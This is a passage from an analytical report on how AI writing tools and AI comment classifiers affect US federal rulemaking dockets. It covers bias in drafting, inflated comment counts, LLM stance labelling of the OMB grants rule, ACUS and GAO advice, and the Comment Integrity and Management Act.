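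Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted this method for Sweden's 2026 election, with newer models and 107 policy proposals. When the prompt did not call a proposal good or bad, none of the six models wrote mostly against any proposal. GPT was usually balanced, while Grok and DeepSeek often wrote only in favour. When the prompt called the proposal a good idea, the models supported it in 83 to 93 percent of cases, and when it called the proposal a bad idea, they opposed it in 97 to 99 percent. A general tendency to avoid objecting is therefore unlikely to explain why GPT-5 mini raised few objections in the comment benchmark.

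At least one of the Swedish prompts labelled "neutral" favours one side, since it asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) measured the effect of prompt wording by comparing templates with more natural requests written by another model. Responses were scored from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral. With prompts meant to be neutral, GPT 5.4 mini's responses averaged 0.48 points from 0 when the request came from a template and 0.07 when it was more natural. In writing tasks about climate change, the average distances were 1.56 and 0.06.

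His results also suggest that a model may follow instructions more fully for one side than the other. With the natural requests, GPT 5.4 mini's texts in favour of urgent climate action scored 1.98 out of 2 for that side, and its texts for the opposite side scored 1.00. On immigration, its texts for more open policies scored 1.82 and those for more restrictive ones scored 0.85. On the adoption of AI, the sceptical texts were stronger. If the same happens with comments, two people on opposite sides of a climate rule could give a chatbot equally firm instructions and receive letters of different strength. They might not notice, and people who write with a slanted assistant can drift towards its view.

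Nobody has published a version of the comment benchmark in which the user states an opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) offers a suitable design. Its prompts present the same news item, such as one about stricter air-quality standards, with the user's social group, the user's opinion, both or neither. Testing a proposed rule under the same four conditions would separate the model's default position from sycophancy toward the user.

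### How often agencies adopt commenters' wording

Spangher and colleagues also examined whether comments change the text of rules. They sampled 1,000 pairs, each matching a claim from a comment with a related provision in the final rule that the agency had modified or added since the proposal. They then used GPT-5 mini to assess whether the agency had adopted the commenter's wording or addressed the point in its own words.

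| | Adopted the wording | Addressed the point in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Modified provisions (800 pairs) | 10.8% | 11.8% |
| New provisions (200 pairs) | 26.0% | 32.0% |

The sample leaves out every provision that the agency kept unchanged, so these figures are not success rates for comments in general. Agencies also answer only some comments. Of those they answered, they agreed with 25 percent, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent.

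A human annotator checked GPT-5 mini's wording labels. The annotator confirmed 80 percent of the 51 cases the model had labelled as adopted wording, but also found adopted wording in most of the 19 cases it had labelled otherwise. If those 19 were typical, the true rate of adopted wording would be above half. It is more likely that the annotator applied the label too generously, since the team had highlighted the language that each comment shared with the final rule.

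Shared wording does not prove that a final rule took the wording from a comment. In one of the study's strongest examples, a commenter argued that a restricted flying area would be active for fewer than 36 days a year and did not need a permanent restriction, and the final rule capped its use at 36 days. The commenter had probably got that figure from the aviation agency.

In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) studied 36 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings from 2010 to 2022. The agency revised 69.0 percent of the requirements that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the others. But when they compared requirements within the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some rules may attract both more comments and more revision.

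Support or opposition in the comments made no clear difference to whether the agency revised a requirement. The agency revised 62.3 percent of requirements with at least one opponent and 68.3 percent of those with at least one supporter. Fan and Yao also cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which agencies made no corresponding change to the rule's text about two-thirds of the times they cited comments.

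No study has measured how often agencies adopt wording from AI-written comments. Models tend to propose amendments, which might make adoption more likely, because an agency can copy an amendment more easily than an expression of anger. But in another of the adopted examples, the comment cited section 3.B of a Bombardier service bulletin, and the aviation agency put that reference into its final rule. A model could have drafted the sentence, but somebody would first have had to know which section of the bulletin mattered.

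## What a docket can and cannot say about public opinion

News reports often sum up a docket by the number of comments and the share that oppose the proposal. In July 2026, both figures circulated widely for a federal grants rule from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and reviews their regulations. The reported total was three times the number of comments OMB eventually posted. The reported opposition, about 94 percent, came from a language model that had processed fewer than a third of the posted comments.

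OMB published the proposal on May 29. It would turn the office's guidance on grants into a binding regulation covering more than $1 trillion in assistance. Political appointees would review every discretionary award before an agency issued it, and agencies could end existing awards more easily. OMB said the changes would improve accountability and transparency, while scientific societies objected that they would weaken peer review of applications. *Proposed Grantmaking Reforms Prompt Huge, Negative Response* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that OMB allowed 45 days for comments and declined requests for more time.

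### A count that anyone could change

The comment total on Regulations.gov rose steeply around the July 13 deadline. It was more than 98,900 on July 9, according to Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments*. On the last day, ACE's *Higher Education Groups Warn OMB Rule Would Shift Grant Decisions* (2026) still put it at nearly 100,000. The University of Washington (2026) reported 341,699 comments at the close, while McKenzie reported 496,769, almost 400,000 more than the July 9 count. The site updated its count once a day, so people who checked at different times could honestly report different totals.

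One person could have caused a jump of that size, because the comment form still had a field for the number of people an attachment represented, and the site added that number to the total. That month, Haddad and Marcum (2026) reported in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* that their own entry of 999,999 had pushed the Bureau of Land Management docket past a million, although the agency had posted only 301 comments.

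Haddad and Marcum argued that the true total for the grants rule was probably closer to the roughly 50,000 comments already online than to 500,000. They were right, though the number of posted comments more than tripled. They later found that OMB had posted 164,654 comments by October, while the site still displayed 496,606 as received.

Some of the gap of 331,952 could be legitimate. Agencies withhold some comments, and an advocacy group could have uploaded a petition with thousands of signatures as a single file. The Environmental Protection Agency posts one copy of a form letter to represent the rest. It received 121,798 comments on a 2025 water rule and posted 2,095. But OMB posted more than 2,000 copies of one form letter, so that practice probably doesn't explain much of its gap.

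To see whether other totals looked wrong, Marcum and Haddad compared the received and posted counts for a random sample of 300 proposed rules. Most matched closely, but the docket for a maintenance order on one Airbus model listed 656,575 comments received and four posted. A Copyright Office rule about paying royalties online had 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that anyone inflated those numbers, but it seems unlikely that so many people had a view on the maintenance of one aircraft model.

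The General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov, removed the question from the comment form on September 4, 2026. Marcum and Haddad dated the change from archived copies of the site's code, which included the question at 12:15 p.m. but not at 3:14 p.m. Six days later the agency relabelled the total as the number of submissions received, including unpublished ones, but did not correct the totals on older dockets.

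Under the new system, a petition with 10,000 signatures should add one to the total, which makes the count harder to fake but a less accurate measure of how many people took part. In a reply to the July post, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord wrote that he had audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and that established organisations had not inflated their numbers. If these groups can no longer report how many people signed a petition, he argued, they will tell every supporter to file separately, which makes more work for officials. He proposed letting only verified organisations upload comments in bulk.

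Posted totals can also fall. In August, STAT's *Comments on OMB research rule mysteriously removed from federal website* (2026) reported that comments had disappeared from the grants docket. Analysts therefore need to keep a copy of the comments so that others can repeat their analysis.

### How a language model labelled the comments

Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, analysed roughly 51,000 comments that OMB had posted by July 9. They worked in five steps:

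1. They downloaded each comment, including the text of attached letters and PDFs.
2. A language model, which Rives (2026) identifies as Claude, recorded whether the comment supported or opposed the rule, what concerns it raised and what kind of person or organisation had sent it.
3. A second pass checked these labels.
4. A separate step grouped nearly identical comments into form-letter campaigns.
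5. Another step linked each comment to the sections of the rule that it cited.

The model labelled 94 percent of the comments as opposed and 6 percent as supportive, with less than 1 percent unclear. About two-thirds of all comments raised political control of grants, and more than half raised the threat to peer review. About 8,400 comments, or 16 percent, were form letters from 210 campaigns. Form letters accounted for one in eight opposing comments, but a single campaign produced nearly nine in ten of the supportive ones.

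Leaving out the form letters makes the result even more lopsided, as it did when Kao analysed the net neutrality docket.

| Comments counted | Opposed | Supportive | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that took a side | about 48,000 | about 2,900 | 94% |
| Same, without form letters | about 42,000 | about 400 | 99% |

These comments are a large sample of the 164,654 that OMB eventually posted, but not a random one, because an agency might post one campaign's letters together or leave long attachments until last. Even so, opponents would be a majority of the whole docket unless the remaining 114,000 comments were very different, with fewer than about 30 percent opposed.

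### Why the newspapers' figures differed

Two news organisations reported AI classifications of nearly the same set of comments in the same week. NASA Watch's *Let's Destroy American Science* quotes the Washington Post's result, which reporters checked by reading a sample. STAT's *Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative* (2026) reports the other, by researchers at the University of North Carolina.

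| Count | Comments | Opposed | Supportive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcum and Haddad | about 51,000 | 94% | 6% | under 1% |
| Washington Post | over 50,000 | at least 88% | about 6% | up to 6% |
| STAT and North Carolina | 52,322 | about 95% | about 1% | about 4% |

The Post found the same level of support as Marcum and Haddad. They differ over a small group of comments that Marcum and Haddad's model labelled as opposed and the Post apparently left unclassified. The Post's use of "at least" also suggests that it counted only clear opposition. Among comments that took a side, the Post's figures give 88 / (88 + 6), or 94 percent opposed, the same as Marcum and Haddad's result.

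Several kinds of comment could be in the disputed group. A comment consisting only of "Please see the attached letter" shows no stance unless the software opens the attachment, as Marcum and Haddad's did. A request for a longer comment period is a complaint about procedure, and its author may or may not oppose the rule.

The North Carolina count put support at 1 percent, or about 500 comments, yet the Post found more than 2,300 copies of one supportive form letter. Those copies would make up about 4 percent of the docket, close to the share that the North Carolina researchers placed on neither side. Their model may have classified the letter as neutral or mixed. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but it shows how classifying one letter differently can move a docket's measured support from 1 to 6 percent.

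Errors of this kind also make a spot check less informative than it looks. A random sample of 200 comments would include about nine copies of the letter, and all nine would be right or wrong together. It would be better to check each form letter once, then draw a separate sample from the other comments.

### Errors in stance labels

Some comments don't clearly support or oppose a rule. The city of Lago Vista, Texas, supported better oversight of federal spending but asked OMB to ensure that reimbursement rules would not delay payments. Marcum and Haddad describe the city as a supporter that recommended revisions. Another analyst could reasonably put it in a separate category for commenters who want changes, but Marcum and Haddad's published totals have no such category. That category could be large, since 44 percent of the human claims in the benchmark by Spangher and colleagues asked for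 a provision to change. A count with only two sides may include many people who want one section rewritten among the opponents of the whole rule.

Agencies are starting to use such labels themselves. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a language model to judge whether commenters support a rule, oppose it or are neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI to detect commenters' sentiment, which can differ from their position on a rule. An angry letter about factory smoke has negative sentiment, but its author may strongly support a proposed limit on smoke.

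The CDC began its project in July 2023 with comments on a quarantine rule. According to *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, an entry in HHS's list of AI projects, staff preferred a general language model because a classifier trained on one rule's comments might not work on the next. Accuracy checks on one rule may not apply to another either, since a model that does well on a quarantine rule may do badly on a grants rule. The entry lists documentation of the training and evaluation data as missing or unavailable.

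A small error rate distorts the results most for the smaller side. If the model wrongly labelled 1 percent of the 42,000 individually worded opposing comments on the grants rule as supportive, that would produce 420 false supporters, slightly more than the table's total of about 400 supportive comments. The finding that nearly everyone opposed the rule would still hold, but a summary of what its independent supporters wanted could be based largely on misread opposing comments. Someone could check the labels by reading all 400 in a day or two.

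Asking a second model to check the first is faster but less reliable, because both may misread a comment in the same way. The models can also disagree. Spangher and colleagues had several models compare pairs of claims from the same docket. When two models both labeled a pair as either agreeing or conflicting, they chose the same label 71 to 84 percent of the time. Comparing two narrow claims is harder than deciding whether a letter opposes a rule, so models probably agree more often on a letter's stance.

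Another concern is that a model might favour text written by models. This would matter most if an agency used software to rank comments by quality or to choose which ones officials read. It would not by itself lead the software to classify an opposing comment as supportive. The benchmark offers only a little evidence on this. GPT-4o mini, which judged whether the models' claims matched human ones, accepted a smaller share of its own claims than of Llama 3.3's, so it did not obviously favour itself. But it was not judging the quality of the claims, and it did not score human claims alongside the models' claims.

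AI wording could still affect stance labels by making comments clearer. Röttger and colleagues found that AI help makes writers seem more confident and slightly more extreme to human readers. If it affects software's labels similarly, fewer AI-written comments will be labeled unclear. Suppose a docket has 1,000 opponents who all use a chatbot and 1,000 supporters who don't. If the software can't classify 2 percent of the opponents' comments and 10 percent of the supporters', it will report 980 opponents and 900 supporters, so an evenly divided docket will appear 52 percent opposed.

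Researchers could test for this by taking comments whose stance is known, having a model reword them without changing that stance, and checking whether the labels change.

### Who comments, and on whose behalf

Even perfect labels would describe only the people who commented. Let *o* be the share of the public that opposes a rule, *s* the share that supports it, and *r* how many times as likely an opponent is to comment as a supporter. The opposed share of the docket is then

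opposed share = *or* / (*or* + *s*)

If the public is evenly split and opponents are 16 times as likely to comment, 94 percent of the comments will be opposed. If 70 percent of the public supports the rule, opponents would have to be about 37 times as likely to comment to produce the same result. Ratios like these are plausible when a rule could harm some people's careers and is expected to bring everyone else a small, distant benefit. Individual researchers and academics alone sent about 7,900 of the comments that Marcum and Haddad analysed.

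The 164,654 posted comments amount to roughly one for every 1,600 American adults. They are strong evidence that many people objected to the rule and cared enough to write. They don't establish the claim in the title of Marcum and Haddad's article that the public rejected it. A spokeswoman for the American Association for the Advancement of Science drew a narrower conclusion, telling McKenzie that the volume showed how concerned the research community was. Marcum and Paine call high totals a "social barometer" but warn that they can obscure the few comments with information that would improve a rule.

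Organised campaigns affect who hears about a proposal and how much work it takes to respond. They don't always produce form letters, so the small share of form letters doesn't support Marcum and Haddad's conclusion that opposition to the grants rule was "overwhelmingly grassroots rather than orchestrated". Opponents had tools that helped them avoid writing identical letters. FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, used AI to build one that turned a person's quiz answers into a draft with highlighted gaps for personal details. The tool had millions of possible combinations of wording, so no two comments should be identical.

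Other groups offered similar help. The American Physical Society's *Comment on Office of Management and Budget proposed rule* (2026) suggested four subjects for comments, and *TEMPLATE* (2026) was a fill-in letter that listed several groups' submission pages. The Society of Family Planning's *Resources to mobilize against the OMB Proposed Rule* (2026) urged people to make their comments "unique" and "specific" and to "demonstrate harm". Someone who followed this advice would probably not be among the 16 percent. The main campaign on the other side used one letter thousands of times, so all of its organising was visible.

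Nobody knows how many opponents used AI tools, and those who did may have been sincere. The form-letter share measures copying, so it can't show which side was more organised. A tally of comments also doesn't show how many people each one represents. The 153-page response from COGR, an association of more than 230 research institutions, counts as one comment, as does each copy of a form letter.

Comments filed under false identities add opinions that nobody expressed, and they too have the most effect on the smaller side. Filing 2,900 false comments in favour of the grants rule would have doubled its apparent support, but making the 51,000 comments look evenly split would have taken about 45,000 false ones.

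Breakdowns by type of commenter are easier to distort than the overall result. Marcum and Haddad counted about 3,300 comments from patients, families and health advocates, based on what the comments said about their senders. Spangher and colleagues classified commenters in much the same way and did not check identities against outside records. A model can classify a comment as a patient's story but can't verify that the patient exists. A few hundred comments from invented patients would hardly change the overall opposition to the rule, but they could noticeably change what patients appeared to want.

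### How AI wording could shift the totals

A docket can also mislead when every commenter is real, if the positions in their comments come from the model. The following calculation illustrates this but is not an estimate for any real docket. It uses the stance figures from the comment benchmark, in which 30.4 percent of human claims opposed a provision outright, compared with 5.1 percent of GPT-5 mini's claims when it was not told which side to take.

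If *α* is the share of claims that come from the unsteered model, then

observed opposition = (1 − *α*) × 30.4% + *α* × 5.1%

With *α* at 20 percent, opposition falls to 25.3 percent. The same calculation for the other positions gives:

| Share of claims from the model | Oppose | Ask for a change | Support | Opponents per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30.4% | 43.8% | 12.2% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 25.3% | 52.2% | 10.2% | 2.5 |
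| 40% | 20.3% | 60.6% | 8.2% | 2.5 |

The balance between opponents and supporters hardly changes, because the model expresses both positions far less often than people do. The main effect is that the docket looks more moderate. An agency might conclude that most of its critics would accept a few amendments, when many of them wanted the provision withdrawn and had let a chatbot choose the wording.

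This effect disappears if users tell the model which position to take. In the Swedish study of AI writing assistants, models almost always opposed a proposal when the prompt called it a bad idea. If every AI user stated a position in the prompt, and AI users opposed proposals as often as other commenters, opposition would stay at about 30.4 percent however many commenters used AI. If three-quarters of the AI-written claims came from such users and the rest from people who let the model choose, a 20 percent AI share would lower opposition by only about 1.3 percentage points, to 29.1 percent.

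The grants docket was probably close to the fully steered case. People who use FASEB's tool, which has "defend research" in its web address, already know which side they are on. A less divisive rule might attract more people who paste the proposal into a chatbot and ask what to say about it.

AI can also change the totals by changing who comments. If a drafting tool leads 10,000 opponents of a proposal to comment when they would otherwise have stayed silent, the share of comments opposing it rises, even though every letter accurately states its sender's view. A detector would flag those letters, but removing them would make the docket a worse record of what people think.

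### Measuring AI's effect on stance

Researchers can't directly measure how AI affects submissions because they can't observe what the same people would have written without it. Each practical method therefore relies on a comparison that other factors could distort.

The easiest approach is to compare the stance of flagged and unflagged comments in one docket, which a researcher could do in an afternoon with a detector and a stance classifier. But people who use AI differ from people who don't. On the grants rule, a group that opposed the proposal was handing out an AI drafting tool, so flagged comments could be more opposed even if AI changed nobody's position. Matching comments by length and type of commenter would remove some of these differences. Detector errors would also distort the comparison by making the two groups look more alike. If 50 percent of AI-written comments and 60 percent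 of human ones are opposed, but a fifth of the flagged comments were written by people, then 52 percent of the flagged comments will be opposed.

Researchers could instead compare dockets from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Spangher and colleagues' collection covers 2016 to 2026, so much of the data already exists. But it also spans four presidential administrations, and opposition depends heavily on what an agency proposes. Rules that agencies issue repeatedly, such as Medicare's annual payment rates, would give a fairer comparison. Even then, opposition to one unpopular payment cut could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

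An experiment with random invitations would deal with many of these differences. Researchers would ask a random sample of adults whether they support a proposal, then invite them all to comment and offer half of them a chatbot. Comparing each person's comment with their earlier answer would show whether the text differed from their opinion. Random invitations would also help with self-selection by reaching people who never normally comment.

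But most people would probably ignore the invitation, and the chatbot could affect who finishes. If it mainly helps people with weak opinions finish a comment, that half's comments will look more moderate even if the chatbot changes nobody's position. This difference would show up in the earlier answers. Some people in the other half would also use their own chatbot. If 80 percent of those offered the tool used AI and 30 percent of the others did too, the offer changed behaviour for only half of the participants. A two-point difference in opposition between the groups would then mean an effect of about 2 / 0.5, or four points, on the people who used AI because of the offer.

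Agencies could also survey people who have already commented. They could ask whether the person sent the comment, whether AI helped, what instructions the person gave it, and what they think of the rule. Of the methods discussed here, only this one would show how often real commenters tell the AI what position to take, which the calculation above depends on. But the people who answer may differ from those who don't, a problem that also weakened the South Coast air district's check. Commenters may also hide their use of AI if they think the agency would take them less seriously for it.

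The agency would probably get more replies, and more honest ones, if it put the survey questions on the confirmation page and promised to store the answers separately from the comment. A program that files comments automatically could fill in the survey too, so the agency would still need to contact some senders another way.

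## What agencies must do with AI-written comments, and whether numbers should count

Lawyers and political scientists disagree about whether an agency should care how many people take each side of a proposed rule. One view is that a comment matters only for its facts and reasons, so it makes no difference who wrote it or how many people agree. Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan and a leading defender of the other view, argues that some rules depend on values as well as evidence, and that agencies should take large numbers of comments about values seriously when deciding them.

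### Reasons or numbers

The law is closer to the first view. As Marcum and Paine point out, the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider the volume of comments. One engineer can show that an emissions estimate is wrong even if a million people support it. An agency that decided by the number of comments would also favour whichever side was better organised.

Mendelson's side can point to the same statute, which invites "data, views, or arguments". If only data and arguments counted, it is hard to see why Congress added "views". Before adopting their 2021 recommendation, ACUS members debated what role public opinion should play and what sorts of "views" should influence agencies, the body's executive director recalled when opening its *Forum on Enhancing Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*. An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours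 stronger regulation, treats the largest dockets as evidence of the public's "hunger to participate in government". Its examples include EPA's 2014 Clean Power Plan, which drew more than four million comments.

A current dispute over forest roads involves both facts and values. Since 2001 the Roadless Rule has protected more than 58 million acres of undeveloped public land, and the Trump administration wants to rescind it, partly to make it easier to prevent wildfires. Scientists can estimate the effect on fires, and the government's study predicted only a "modest" improvement, but no study can settle how much a forest without roads is worth. KJZZ's *More than a million responses were sent to the government* (2026) reports that the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, analysed about 400,000 published comments and found over 99 percent opposed to the change. The group's spokeswoman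 concluded that the public "overwhelmingly supports protections".

A docket isn't a poll, because it records only the people who cared enough to write. But Mendelson's argument holds even so. The Forest Service could accept that the 400,000 comments are unrepresentative and still owe their writers an explanation of why it values the forests differently than they do. It could also treat such a lopsided response as a reason to survey a random sample of people. This seems the most defensible use of numbers, since it leads the agency to gather better evidence than the count itself.

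### What AI changes for each side

If only reasons matter, an objection to a cost estimate deserves the same answer whether a chatbot or an economist wrote it. IRS officials took this position when they told GAO that they must consider and address unique comments whether or not AI generated them. The difficulty is that a person can use AI to produce a plausible ten-page letter in minutes, but an official needs much longer to find out whether it contains anything new.

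Invented citations add to the work of reviewing comments. Suppose 1,000 people file letters drafted by a chatbot, each with three citations, and staff need ten minutes to look up each citation. That is 500 hours, or about three months of one person's working time. Staff can skip a citation if the point it supports could not affect the decision, but they have to work that out first. An agency that ignored every letter with a chatbot's style would save that time but might miss one that identified a real flaw.

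For Mendelson's side, AI weakens the link between the number of comments and the strength of public feeling. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a proposal has upset a wide section of the public, which is odds of 1 to 4. Then 50,000 hostile comments arrive. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of that response if concern is wide / chance of it if concern is narrow)

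Suppose an official puts the odds that public concern is wide at 1 to 4, then receives 50,000 comments. If that many comments are 20 times as likely when concern is wide as when it is not, the odds rise to 5 to 1, a probability of 83 percent. If easily generated text and automated filing make them only twice as likely, the same 50,000 comments raise the odds to 1 to 2, or 33 percent.

Comments from sincere people who use AI distort the count much less than comments filed under false names, unless those people take their position from the model. But the agency loses some information about effort, because it can no longer assume that a long letter took an evening to write.

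If agencies used comment counts only to decide when to do further research, people would also have less reason to fake them. A contractor who invented 50,000 opponents would only prompt a survey of a random sample, which is much harder to rig than a comment form.

### What ACUS recommended in 2021

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) adopted Recommendation 2021-1 in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It advises agencies on processing comments but not on how much weight to give them.

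For mass comments, ACUS wanted the General Services Administration to provide a shared deduplication tool. It said agencies could post a single example of identical comments, or only the parts that differ, as long as they explained what they had done and told people how to check that their comments had arrived. Any total an agency reports should still include the copies. Under this advice, the angling club's campaign would appear in the docket as one letter, but the total would still include its 4,000 copies.

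ACUS also suggested that agencies welcome one submission with many signatures instead of thousands of separate letters. That option has become less attractive to campaigners. Since the change to the comment form that Marcum and Haddad documented, a petition from the club would add one to the public total instead of 4,000.

ACUS recommends that agencies, "to the extent feasible", flag the comments they have identified as computer-generated, or store them separately and record this in the docket. If an agency relies on such a comment, it should acknowledge this when it publishes the final rule. People who find their names on comments they did not send should be able to have those comments anonymised or removed, even after the deadline. An agency can still rely on a comment that it knows is falsely attributed, but it should keep an anonymised copy in the docket.

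The advice on flagging works only if an agency can identify computer-generated comments, and today's detectors aren't reliable enough to support a public label. In the earlier example of a docket with 2 percent AI text and a detector with a 2 percent false positive rate, people had written about half of the flagged comments. Publishing those flags would wrongly accuse hundreds of people. An agency would need other evidence, such as upload records or an admission by the sender.

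Some of the other advice remains more useful. ACUS told agencies to put specific questions in their proposals if they knew what information would help. For example, a hospital regulator could ask how many night shifts ran below a certain staffing level last year. Answering that requires staffing records, so a chatbot's ability to write fluently about staffing in general isn't enough.

ACUS is studying the subject again. On October 26, 2026, it asked for views by December 28 on how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments. The notice mentions "algorithmic tools" but not artificial intelligence, according to National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input*. The project's consultant is Steven Balla, who also worked on the 2021 background report, according to Dooling's *ACUS Request for Comments on Processing Public Comments in Agency Rulemaking*.

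According to the National Law Review, agencies will likely implement any new recommendations promptly, although these are not binding. The IRS's record gives some reason to doubt that.

### GAO's audit of the IRS

In a July 2026 audit, GAO compared the IRS's procedures with ACUS's advice. The handbook IRS staff follow when writing regulations mentions neither mass campaigns nor AI. The IRS has no formal definition of a mass comment, no set number of comments that triggers special procedures, and no way to identify comments written with AI.

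The IRS has software that finds duplicate comments, but it bought the software for litigation and has used it on only about five proposed rules. Officials said that uploading the comments and setting up accounts takes so long that reading by hand is sometimes quicker. The software has no AI features, so it would probably not help much with letters that a chatbot had worded differently for each sender.

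GAO recommended that the IRS establish procedures for identifying, documenting and dealing with mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury Department, which answered for the IRS, disagreed, saying the existing guidelines reflected extensive experience with mass comments and were deliberately "non-prescriptive". GAO replied that the handbook contains no specific guidance on the subject.

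Treasury's argument about scale has some support. GAO picked ten proposed tax rules at random, and four had drawn five comments or fewer. The two large dockets, on digital assets and hydrogen, did not substantially delay the final rules either. But the officials attributed that to having enough staff "at the time", which doesn't explain how they would handle a larger docket or work with fewer staff.

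GAO's recommendation is also hard to carry out as worded, because no procedure can reliably identify AI-assisted comments. The IRS could still write a useful policy without identifying them, by deciding who checks doubtful citations, how staff group letters that make the same argument in different words, and what the agency tells the public about both.

### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

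Congress is considering a bill that would require every agency to have such a policy. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, introduced H.R. 9643 in 2026 to amend the E-Government Act of 2002, which covers online dockets. The committee chairman, James Comer, offered a replacement in July. The table compares Higgins's text, the House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), with Comer's, the House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026).

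| Subject | Higgins's text | Comer's text |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a human submitted each electronic comment | Required | Required |
| Label on mass comments | Required | Required |
| Posting one copy of a mass comment | Allowed | Left out |
| Number of copies shown on the posted one | Required | Left out |
| Guidance from OMB | Within 240 days | Within 240 days |
| Each agency's policy on mass and computer-generated comments | Within a year | Within a year |
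| GAO study of computer-generated comments | Within two years | Within two years |

Agencies would have to check, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human is submitting each comment. Regulations.gov already has a test of this kind. Because the check doesn't cover who wrote the text, a nurse who used a chatbot to write her comment would pass, and so would a lobbyist who signed a retired teacher's name. It is less clear how the requirement would apply to bulk uploads, which Regulations.gov accepts through a channel for software. If an angling club's computer filed 4,000 letters from real members, OMB would have to decide whether humans had submitted them.

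Both texts define a mass comment as part of an organised submission of many "identical, or substantively identical" comments from different people. That wording could cover letters that a chatbot has reworded for each member. But software that groups letters by meaning can also include independent ones, which the agency would then label as part of a campaign. The bill requires only a "reasonable" determination, and its sponsors call mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process", so the label need not count against anyone, though officials and reporters may still treat it as if it does.

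The clauses on posting copies had support in the previous Congress. In Vote Smart's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, a supporter tells the House that members sometimes receive the same paragraph 3,000 times, and that agencies posting one sample would still have to show how many copies they received. Some agencies, including EPA, already post single copies. Under Comer's text, they would have no explicit permission to do so and no duty to print the number on the copy.

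Both texts define a computer-generated comment as one "the substance of which is primarily generated by computer software", including AI, rather than by a human being. This is close to ACUS's final definition, so the nurse's letter would probably fall outside this one too. The definition is harder to apply when someone tells a chatbot to oppose a rule and lets it find all the reasons, because the opinion is the person's but most of the substance comes from the software.

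The bill neither bans computer-generated comments nor requires a label on them, so the definition matters only for the agencies' policies and the GAO study. GAO would have to report how to identify such comments, how they affect rulemaking, how common they are and how common they are likely to be five years later. That study could be the most valuable part of the bill, because the two published tests of whole dockets cover only 851 comments.

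The House Oversight Committee approved an amended version on July 22, 2026, by 24 votes to 19, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Legis1 reports that the vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour. The amended version was probably Comer's, since the committee's summary in *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) covers the human check and the agency policies but not the posting of samples. Higgins said that he had changed the language to meet the Democrats' concerns and that "no one should oppose this bill".

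LegiScan lists no action after the committee vote. A similar bill got further in the last Congress. Its supporters brought it up in May 2024 under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, 2024). It passed the House and reached the Senate's calendar on December 17, too late for a vote before that Congress ended (FastDemocracy, *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024*, 2024).

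### How agencies read comments with AI

Agencies have their own reasons to use AI on a large docket. *Artificial Intelligence for Processing Public Comments* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Cadmus, describes how EPA handles comments now. Staff download them from Regulations.gov, convert them to a standard format, sort them by topic code and organise them for technical experts, with several quality checks. Cadmus thinks AI could take over parts of this process while people check the critical steps. The firm has a commercial interest in the idea, but sorting by topic is the kind of task that language models do well.

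The idea of using software to analyze public comments predates chatbots. In *Computationally Assisted Regulatory Participation* (2018), Livermore, Eidelman and Grom argued that language-processing software could turn large volumes of comments from a burden into a source of information for agencies. The CDO Council's *Implementing Federal-Wide Comment Analysis Tools* (2021) describes a federal pilot of such software.

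Interviews with officials suggest that adoption of AI tools for reading comments is uneven. IRS lawyers told GAO that other offices had discussed such tools, but that they would first have to decide whether the analysis satisfied the APA. GAO's auditors used a language model to find themes in the public's suggestions for the IRS's annual plan, and cautioned that a different approach might find additional themes.

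The Department of Transportation is much keener on using AI. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), a republished ProPublica investigation, draws on interviews with six of the department's staff and notes of its meetings. The department plans to draft rules with a version of Google's Gemini, and its general counsel said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. Some staff were alarmed because the department's rules are meant to prevent plane crashes and pipeline explosions. The interviews concern drafting more than reading comments, but an agency that wants to draft rules this quickly may not want to spend months on the comments it receives.

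Britain has published a measure of how well such a tool works. The government's Consult software uses a language model to propose themes for a consultation, lets officials edit the list, and then assigns each response to the themes. Its first live use, in 2025, was on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials also read the responses themselves, and the government's evaluation gave the tool an F1 score of 0.76 against their labels. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

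F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the two were equal, each would be 76 percent, so the tool would have missed about a quarter of the themes officials assigned. Two officials would also have some of those disagreements. The government found that the disagreements made almost no difference to the ranking of the themes, and the ranking is mostly what a ministry wants from a summary.

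A US agency needs more than a ranking, because it can lose a court case by overlooking a single letter. Suppose a docket contains 20 significant issues, each raised in only one letter, and the software has a 5 percent chance of missing each issue, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A tool that summarises a docket well can therefore still leave the agency open to a legal challenge. It would be safer for people to read every distinct letter and use the software only to set the reading order.

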